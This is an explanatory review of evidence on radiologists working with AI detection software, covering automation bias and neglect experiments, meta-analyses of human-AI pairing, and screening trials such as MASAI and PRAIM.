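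Someone would have to reread some of the roughly 3,604 scans that both the reader and the model called clear. If 15 of those scans contain an aneurysm, or one in 240, an expert who reread a random 500 would expect to find about two. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the scans, or about 22, could still contain an aneurysm.

A larger study also could not count the aneurysms that both the software and the radiologists missed, because experts reviewed only scans that one or the other had flagged. AuntMinnie's *AANS* reports that researchers at Stony Brook University used RapidAI software to analyse 11,694 consecutive CT angiograms. They confirmed 524 aneurysms, of which the software found 460 and the radiologists 372. The software alone found 150 and the radiologists alone found 63. Capture-recapture suggests that both missed about 30 more,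 again if the errors are independent. The study looked back at scans from a single centre, and RapidAI announced the results itself, according to NeuroNews' *"Largest real-world study of its kind" demonstrates RapidAI's ability*.

### How often pairs beat the better partner

The broadest evidence comes from outside radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to writing.

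To compare such different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, and corrected for small samples. The result is called Hedges' g. Pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

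These are averages, so they don't show what share of pairs beat the better partner. The results also varied widely, and the researchers attribute almost 98% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance, so a hospital can't use the −0.23 average to predict results for its own radiologists.

Much of the variation depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The pairing formula would predict this, since a person working with a strong model has little to add and many correct answers to reject by mistake.

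Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust advice about it. They illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used AI of the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. That is lower than the AI's own score, so they must have rejected at least 5% of its correct answers. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

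In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a radiologist does with detection software. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. But many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which would count a missed aneurysm the same as a false alarm, though the miss is far worse. The researchers give radiology as a case where keeping a person involved may be worthwhile despite lower average accuracy, if that person prevents rare and very serious errors.

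Newer AI has not removed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because the other experiments hadn't tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the data may contain errors. Since the analysis excluded simple predictive models, it is more relevant to software that drafts reports than to conventional detection software.

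The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. Comparing the human–AI pair with the better of the two alone, g was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Explanations seemed to help only when people also got feedback: g was 0.30 with both and −0.31 with explanations alone.

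No experiment in the set varied only feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, it is difficult to provide in radiology, because a radiologist who calls a mammogram normal may not learn for two years that the woman had cancer. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

They also point out that complementarity is well documented when people and AI judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. Northwell's figures come from independent judgements, because its radiologists finished their reports before anyone compared them with the software's findings. If radiologists see the software's answer while reading, the two judgements are no longer independent, and both a and r can change.

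## What readers do with a model's advice

A radiologist who sees a model's output before making a diagnosis can misuse it in two ways. *Automation bias* means accepting a wrong output and so making an error the radiologist would have avoided unaided. *Automation neglect* means giving the output less weight than its accuracy deserves. Experiments with radiologists have found both.

### The chest X-ray experiment

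Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to judge X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each possible finding was present. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the predictions of a model called CheXpert, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or both. A finding counted as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%.

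The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks filled with something other than air) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists' AUCs. A statistical formula combining the model's prediction with the radiologist's unaided judgement reached 0.88, which shows that combining the two could improve on the model alone.

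The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. Seeing the predictions made them no more accurate on average, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the model's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%, but part of that benefit may come from the reference standard, since the five experts who set it had seen the history too.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the model gave a probability near zero and got worse when it gave a middling one. Its predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Extra information shouldn't hurt anyone who weighs it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues set out to estimate how the radiologists were weighing it.

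### Two errors in combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a model's score with a reader's own opinion. It works in odds, so a 40% chance becomes 40 to 60, or 0.67. The reader multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the model's score is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version that allows for mistakes:

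log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(reader's own odds)

A perfect reader would have b, the weight given to the model's score, and d, the weight given to the reader's own opinion, both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight and the model's score about a quarter of the weight it should have had, a pattern called automation neglect.

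The second error is that the radiologists behaved as if they were using the likelihood ratio for patients in general, when they should have used the ratio for patients who look the same to the radiologist reading the X-ray. The general ratio would be correct only if the model's score were independent of what the radiologist had already seen, which it can't be because both come from the same X-ray.

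This can mislead. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow in 80 of those 100 and in 120 of the other 900, so a patient with a shadow has a 40% chance of having the disease. The radiologist then sees the model's score.

| Model's score | All patients (diseased / healthy) | Patients with a shadow (diseased / healthy) | Correct chance, given a shadow | Reader who assumes independence | Same reader, with the estimated weights |
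|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64 / 36 | 60 / 20 | 75% | 91% | 59% |
| Middling | 24 / 120 | 16 / 60 | 21% | 55% | 45% |
| Low | 12 / 744 | 4 / 40 | 9% | 9% | 30% |

Among all patients, a middling score is 1.8 times as common in the diseased as in the healthy, which suggests disease. Among patients with a shadow, however, it is evidence against disease, because most diseased patients with a shadow get a high score. It should lower the estimated chance of disease from 40% to 21%. A reader who treats the score as independent of the shadow raises the estimate to 55%. With the weights estimated from the experiment, the reader raises it to 45%, which is still the wrong direction. With a high or low score, the same reader adjusts the estimate in the right direction but not far enough.

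The example reproduces the pattern in the experiment, where confident predictions of no disease helped and uncertain ones did harm. Giving the model too little weight can't cause such harm by itself, because a reader who adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, changes a decision only when the evidence justifies it.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by how a reader who ignored the overlap would respond to the model's prediction. In 22.5% of them, such a reader would move in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' actual error rose when they saw the prediction. In 25.1%, the reader would move in the right direction without overshooting, and the actual error fell by more than twice as much as it rose in the first group. In the remaining 52.4%, the reader would move in the right direction but possibly too far, and the actual error rose somewhat. Across all the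 assessments, these changes almost exactly cancel out.

The radiologists don't seem to have been careless. A randomly assigned chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and they did about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the same X-rays. The account of their reasoning is less certain than the basic result because the researchers hadn't registered that part of the analysis in advance. CheXpert is a research model from 2019, and readers saw only a list of its probabilities. A product that marks the image might lead to different mistakes.

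### Who gained and who lost

With the model's help, 48% of the radiologists improved. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had earlier tried to work out who benefits, using 140 radiologists from the same experiment and 15 findings. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all the findings, the model's effect ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. For whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

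Experience didn't predict which radiologists would gain from a model's advice. Yu and colleagues tested years in practice, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools as predictors, separately and together. The radiologists whose backgrounds suggested a larger benefit gained 0.07 points on average, and the others gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36. The review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* lists some older studies in which less experienced doctors gained most and others in which more experienced doctors did.

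Weaker readers didn't reliably gain more either, and Yu and colleagues' analysis casts doubt on some claims that they do. A radiologist who happens to read ten X-rays badly without the model will probably do better on a second reading of the same ten, whether or not the model helps, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. A study that measures both skill and improvement on those ten X-rays will therefore make weak readers appear to benefit. When Yu and colleagues deliberately analysed their data that way, they found a strong link between poor unaided performance and improvement. The link was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

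A radiologist with 20 years of experience does not necessarily make better use of a model. One plausible reason is that those years taught them to read X-rays, which is a different skill from judging when a particular piece of software is right. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found some support for this in the data from all 227 radiologists. He compared each radiologist's average confidence with their actual accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the model. Less accurate radiologists also gained more once he took this gap into account.

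These effects are too small and uncertain for a hospital to use in deciding which radiologists should get the software. A difference of one standard deviation in this gap was associated with about half a percentage point of extra accuracy, roughly the same as the average gain from using the model. The link was not statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or when he limited the analysis to a list of 140 radiologists supplied with Yu and colleagues' code.

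The accuracy of the advice mattered more. Yu and colleagues found that inaccurate predictions worsened readers' performance on all findings combined and on half of the findings individually.

### When the model misses a cancer

Several studies have tested how readers respond to wrong advice. In one, Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions supposedly came from AI, and some were wrong. Radiologists at every level of expertise were much less accurate on the mammograms with wrong suggestions, according to RSNA (2023). HealthITAnalytics quotes Dratsch as saying that even very experienced radiologists followed the wrong suggestions, though less than their junior colleagues did.

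Wrong advice can lead a reader to report a cancer that isn't there or miss one that is. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* calls these errors of commission and omission. A newer experiment suggests that experienced readers are much more vulnerable to omission.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software, then read them again six weeks later with its marks. The set included 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 mammograms on which it had raised a false alarm.

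On the 14 cancers the model missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone, but only five or six with the software. This sensitivity is *r* in the earlier pairing formula, the share of the model's misses that the reader finds.

False alarms had the opposite effect, making readers more likely to call a healthy woman's mammogram normal. Median specificity on those mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. The software gave each mark a score and displayed any mark that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did with the software. A low score may have reassured them about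 something that had already worried them.

The order of the rounds could also explain both results, because all ten readers did the unaided round first. If they became less inclined to recall women in the second round, sensitivity would fall and specificity would rise even if the software had no influence. A second unaided round would have tested this. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' gaze changed only on cases where the software was wrong, which is evidence against this explanation. On the missed cancers, their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

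The same shift in attention can help when the model's marks are right. Jessie Gommers and her colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) describes as a more efficient search.

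Whether a screening programme gains overall depends on how often the software misses a cancer. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100, and the readers' sensitivity on those ten falls by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' study. The readers would then miss about three more cancers. To make up for them, the software would have to raise the readers' sensitivity on the other 90 by about 3.6 points. That is quite possible, but a result from cancers chosen because the software missed them can't show whether it happens.

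### When radiologists overrule a better model

Radiologists reading prostate MRI scans made the opposite mistake in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Eight radiologists each read 75 scans, 23 of them from patients whose biopsies had confirmed a significant cancer. For each scan, they recorded a diagnosis, saw the model's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. At least a month later, they saw a summary of how they, the model and the two together had performed. They then read 100 scans with the model's answer on screen from the start.

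The two rounds had 50 scans in common:

| Method | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.675 | 62.5% |
| Radiologist first, then the model's answer | 0.711 | 65.7% |
| Performance summary, then the model's answer at once | 0.708 | 64.7% |
| Model alone | 0.763 | 70.0% |

The model helped the radiologists, but they would have done even better by accepting all of its answers. In the first round, the average radiologist disagreed with the model on 22.6 of the 75 scans and changed their diagnosis on only 4.6 of those. Judging from the published accuracies, roughly three in four of those changes were correct. When radiologists disagreed with the model and kept their own diagnosis, they were right 44% of the time.

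The study is small. Its model wasn't especially good, so the radiologists had some reason to doubt it. They may also have preferred an unnecessary biopsy to a missed cancer, in which case plain accuracy isn't quite the right measure. But the model was also more sensitive, finding 15 of the 16 cancers in the shared scans, while the radiologists alone found an average of 13.

After all eight radiologists had seen the model's answers, their majority vote was right on 73.3% of scans in the first round, compared with 69.3% for the model. In the second round, the vote was right on 75% of scans and the model on 76%. Few hospitals could have eight radiologists read every prostate scan.

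### How one reader can do both

The mammography readers seem to trust the model too much and the prostate readers too little, partly because researchers measure the two errors differently. Automation neglect concerns the average weight a reader gives the model, while automation bias concerns the cases where the model is wrong. Any reader who gives the model some weight will sometimes repeat its mistakes, even if that weight is right. So an experiment that covers only the model's errors will nearly always show some automation bias, but it can't establish whether readers trusted the model too much overall.

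A reader who weighs every case the same way can still make both errors. Suppose a radiologist gives a weight of 1 to their own opinion and 0.26 to the model's, and reports disease when the probability is above 50%. On two scans, the model gives a score that is nine times as common among healthy patients as among diseased ones. On the first scan, the radiologist is 60% sure of cancer. The score brings this down to 46%, and they call the scan normal. If the patient does have cancer, this is automation bias. On the second scan, the radiologist is 90% sure. The score should bring them down to 50%, but they go down only to 84% and report cancer. If the patient is healthy, the radiologist has neglected good advice.

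The reader's confidence in their own judgment of a scan matters as much as their general attitude to AI. A weak influence from the model is enough to change a decision on a faint cancer, where the reader is undecided, but not on a scan where they have already made up their mind.

The way a model's advice is displayed probably matters too. In the mammography study, the software erred by leaving a cancer unmarked, so the reader had no suggestion to question. In the prostate study, the radiologists had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the model's contrary answer. These differences could push readers towards bias in the first case and neglect in the second. But the studies also differed in the type of scan, the model and the readers, so comparing them can't prove that the display was responsible.

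Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both chest X-ray papers, described the situation for RSNA (2025) as "stuck between distrust and dependence."

### Whether explanations help

A reader who could see why a model reached its answer might be able to tell good advice from bad. For an image, the usual explanation is a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure, along with a model's predictions. They deliberately biased some of the models, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients. The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and heat maps showing that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the image did not reliably restore their accuracy.

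The type of explanation can also change how readily doctors accept advice. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared *local* explanations, which mark the relevant area of the patient's own X-ray, with *global* ones, which show similar images from earlier patients. Doctors given local explanations were more accurate when the advice was right, and they accepted advice more quickly whether it was right or wrong.

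Language models can present their reasoning in fluent prose, which may be harder to resist than a heat map. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with advice from OpenAI's models. Better written reasoning made readers less likely to reject correct advice, but it also multiplied the odds of accepting incorrect advice by 1.71. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of incorrect suggestions, they would then accept 42%. In one case, four of five readers agreed with a persuasive explanation for the wrong type of chest tumour.

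In this study, expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting wrong advice. But Song and colleagues didn't assign good and bad reasoning at random, so the cases with persuasive wrong answers may also have been harder. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases using image descriptions that radiologists had written, while GPT-4o was right in 27% using the images themselves. Both models are now old, and the two setups differ in too many ways to show how much the model or the type of input contributed.

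The most encouraging result for heat maps comes from Milan, where six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms, some with manipulated AI output. Among the least experienced, the share of manipulated cases that led to a biased decision fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heat maps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Those figures come from two people, since the six were divided equally into three levels of experience. The radiologists also worked through the conditions one after another, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

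Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan study, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong answer more convincing. A heat map seems especially unlikely to help with a cancer the model missed, since the reader needs to look at the area the model treated as unimportant.

### Reading order, confidence, feedback and training

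Pesapane's first piece of advice to trainees is to form an opinion before opening the AI output. This is sensible because a reader who has already found the cancer can't be falsely reassured when the software doesn't mark it. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that readers in the large Swedish MASAI trial worked this way, first looking at each mammogram without the software's marks. The trial didn't compare this with showing the marks immediately, so it provides no evidence about which order is better.

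The direct evidence suggests that reading first reduces automation bias partly by making readers less willing to take any advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. The prostate study weakly supports this. Radiologists' final answers agreed with the model 75.5% of the time when they read first and 78.4% when they saw its answer at once, and accuracy hardly differed. Reading first also took longer, with a median of 145 seconds on the shared scans, compared with 116 when the answer was shown from the start.

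So the best order may depend on which error does more harm. A hospital that is most worried about missing cancers has a reason to make readers look at the image before seeing the software's output, particularly if the software is known to miss a certain kind of cancer. But that rule could make things worse if readers already reject good advice. Gommers and her colleagues are now testing whether to show the output immediately or only on request, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*.

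Another possible remedy is to show the model's confidence, but radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw each prediction as a probability and still handled the uncertain ones badly. The reader in the shadow example knows the exact score but goes wrong because they don't know what it adds to what they have already seen. Song and colleagues found that readers used advice better when the language model was more confident, but confident answers may just be easier to use well. A more drastic option is to withhold uncertain predictions altogether, which the three-zone mammography system described earlier partly does.

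In the prostate study, radiologists received feedback on overall performance, which showed that the model was more accurate than they were. They had to answer a question to prove they had read the summary, but their later accuracy with the model's help was no better. The researchers introduced the summary and the new reading order together, so one could have helped while the other did harm. The summary also didn't show radiologists in which disagreements they should have accepted the model's answer. Feedback on individual cases might teach that, and it seemed to help in the studies outside radiology that Berger and colleagues re-examined.

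There is little evidence on whether training helps readers use a model's advice. Before the chest X-ray experiment began, the radiologists learned how the model worked and how accurate it was, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. They still made both errors. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without the training. Conti and colleagues recommend training about cognitive biases and standardized reading procedures, but do not report testing these measures.

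Changing the software may be easier than changing how readers use it. Because the mammography readers coped well with false marks but badly when marks were missing, Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers. Readers would then have more marks to look at. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

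### What is missing from the laboratory

All these experiments include far more disease, and often far more model errors, than a clinic would see. In the mammography study, the software was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Readers who keep noticing mistakes should become more sceptical, so the drop in sensitivity could be larger in a screening programme where the software is right hundreds of times in a row. But readers in real screening expect nearly every mammogram to be normal, and they may overlook more of the faint cancers even without the software. Their unaided sensitivity would then be lower and have less room to fall.

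The readers also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. A radiologist who might have to explain a missed cancer to the patient or a court could follow the model more often than in an experiment, or could recall everyone it flags to be safe. The bonus in the chest X-ray study is a poor substitute for the pressure of having to answer to a patient or a court.

Finally, most readers had little time to get used to the model. The mammography readers had limited experience with AI, and the prostate radiologists saw fewer than 200 scans each. Habits can change with longer use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the positive results from new software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they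 may have stopped checking it as carefully; either would raise the rate of agreement.

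## What happened when models entered clinics

To find out whether patients do better once a hospital installs a model, researchers have to study working clinics, where many other things change at the same time. In a randomized trial, the patients whose images go through the model are chosen at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If radiologists or hospitals choose them, the groups may differ from the start. Comparing one hospital before and after it installed the model gives weaker evidence still, and counting what the model found, with no comparison group, gives the weakest.

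An earlier kind of software spread through US breast screening before anyone had good evidence that it worked there.

### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. In early laboratory studies, it did well at marking the cancers on selected mammograms. Radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and estimates its cost at more than $400 million a year.

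In 2007, Joshua Fenton and his colleagues published the first large study of computer-aided detection in ordinary clinics. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which installed the software during the study. With the software, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, but there was no clear increase in cancers found, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Specificity at the seven facilities fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, as NEJM Clinician reports, so false alarms rose from about 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. For every real cancer it marked, the software made about 2,000 false marks that a radiologist had to dismiss.

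The radiologists in Fenton's study were new to the software, and many facilities still used film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

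Some of these radiologists read mammograms both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% versus 89.6%). Automation bias could explain this if they were reassured when the software marked nothing. But the mammograms weren't randomly assigned to be read with or without the software, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

A randomized English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), had a better result. In the trial, 31,057 women had their mammograms read by two readers, by one reader with detection software, or in most cases by both methods. Among women who had both, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with software found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so the software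 probably helped the single reader.

The trial has the stronger design, but it covered three centres, while the US studies followed hundreds of radiologists in everyday practice. Software of this kind could apparently replace a second reader in a trial and still add nothing when clinics across a country bought it. Today's models are far more accurate, but they too could help less in everyday use than in trials.

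### The Swedish randomized trial

The best evidence on a modern model comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial product. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial worked.

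After each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to the AI group or the control group. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they looked at the images first without marks, then with the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, with no analysis by the software.

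This saves work because most women get one reading instead of two. It was reasonable to expect few extra misses, because earlier studies had found that 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10, and exams with that score would still get two readings.

In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the control group's 83,231. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a 44.2% reduction for the full trial. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

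The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screens, because radiologists using the new method could detect more cancers, many of them harmless, and still miss dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The last two rows below are approximate numbers of women, calculated from the published rates.

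| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women with a cancer found at screening | 339 | 262 |
| Women with an interval cancer | 82 | 93 |

### What the trial establishes

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, allowing for the work the new method would save. The observed ratio was 1.55/1.76, or 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end is below 1.20, the AI-supported method passed.

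It passed narrowly, though, and passing doesn't mean that the model reduced interval cancers. The confidence interval includes 1, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. At the unfavourable end, there would be about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. Each screening programme has to judge whether that would be acceptable in return for nearly halving the reading workload. The types of interval cancer are somewhat reassuring. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer outside the least aggressive subtype (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences without a statistical test.

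The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant and also held for invasive cancers. However, only a little under half of the improvement comes from cancers that would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had about 77 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If screening had found only those 11 extra cancers, sensitivity would have been about 77%.

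The other 66 or so are harder to interpret. The groups were assigned at random, so both should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the 66 were probably cancers that standard reading would have caught at the next round, and finding those early may well help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them is *overdiagnosis*, which exposes women to treatment they don't need.

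In the interim analysis, the AI group had 41 more cancers than the control group. Of these, 19 were invasive and 22 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread beyond where they formed. Some in situ cancers turn invasive and others never do. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the AI's effect on both is unknown.

The trial also tested a whole procedure, so the gain in detection can't be attributed to any one part. It could have come from the marks, the score, the instruction to recall nearly everyone in the top 1%, or radiologists having more time for each suspicious case. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups and knew which group they were reading for. If using the software taught them to notice more, they may also have read the control group's mammograms better, which would have made the model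 look less useful than it was.

The radiologists in the Transpara trial all worked at one unit in Malmö, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial used one version of Transpara and one manufacturer's mammography machines. A programme with other machines, another product or less experienced radiologists would need its own evidence. Although the trial was large, its AI group had only about 420 cancers. A type that made up 5% of them would have appeared about 21 times, too few to rule out a serious weakness in detecting it.

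### When radiologists choose whether to use the model

PRAIM, a German study, was more than four times as large and much closer to ordinary practice. It included 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of women. At least one radiologist used the software to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, and no radiologist used it for the other 201,079. Some of the researchers were from Vara, the company that makes the software.

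Vara's product tagged a little over half of the examinations as "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of those unsuspicious, an alert marked the worrying area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Each radiologist chose, examination by examination, whether to use Vara's viewer or the usual one, so the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The "normal" tag was already visible in the list when the radiologists chose. Some got into the habit of reading the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switching to the other program for the rest, because Vara's viewer lacked some tools for examining suspicious cases and didn't work smoothly with the viewers their colleagues used. As a result, the software's group got too many easy examinations. In that group, 59.4% had a "normal" tag, compared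 with 53.3% in the other.

The researchers learned about this while the study was running and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its tag and the set of radiologists who read it. They then weighted each examination by its estimated chance of being in the other group, which gives the most weight overall to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either. If a set of radiologists used the software for 90% of their normal-tagged examinations, each of those counts for 0.1 and each of the other 10% counts for 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight.

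| | With the software | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The weighting more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a large increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The AI group's larger share of easy examinations can't explain the change in recalls, because it should have lowered the group's recall rate before weighting. The change probably comes from the radiologists, since those who used the software most seem to have recalled more women even without it.

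The favourable result depends heavily on the correction being right. Eisemann and colleagues checked it in several ways, including by running the same analysis on a dummy intervention that should have had no effect. The difference was 0.8%, close to zero as expected, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check does not rule out a bias more than half the size of the reported gain.

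The correction also treats all examinations without a "normal" tag as alike, though some are much more suspicious than others. Of these examinations, the software rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the software group and 3.3% in the comparison group. This difference is small, and weighting by radiologist may remove some of it, but it would bias the results in the software's favor.

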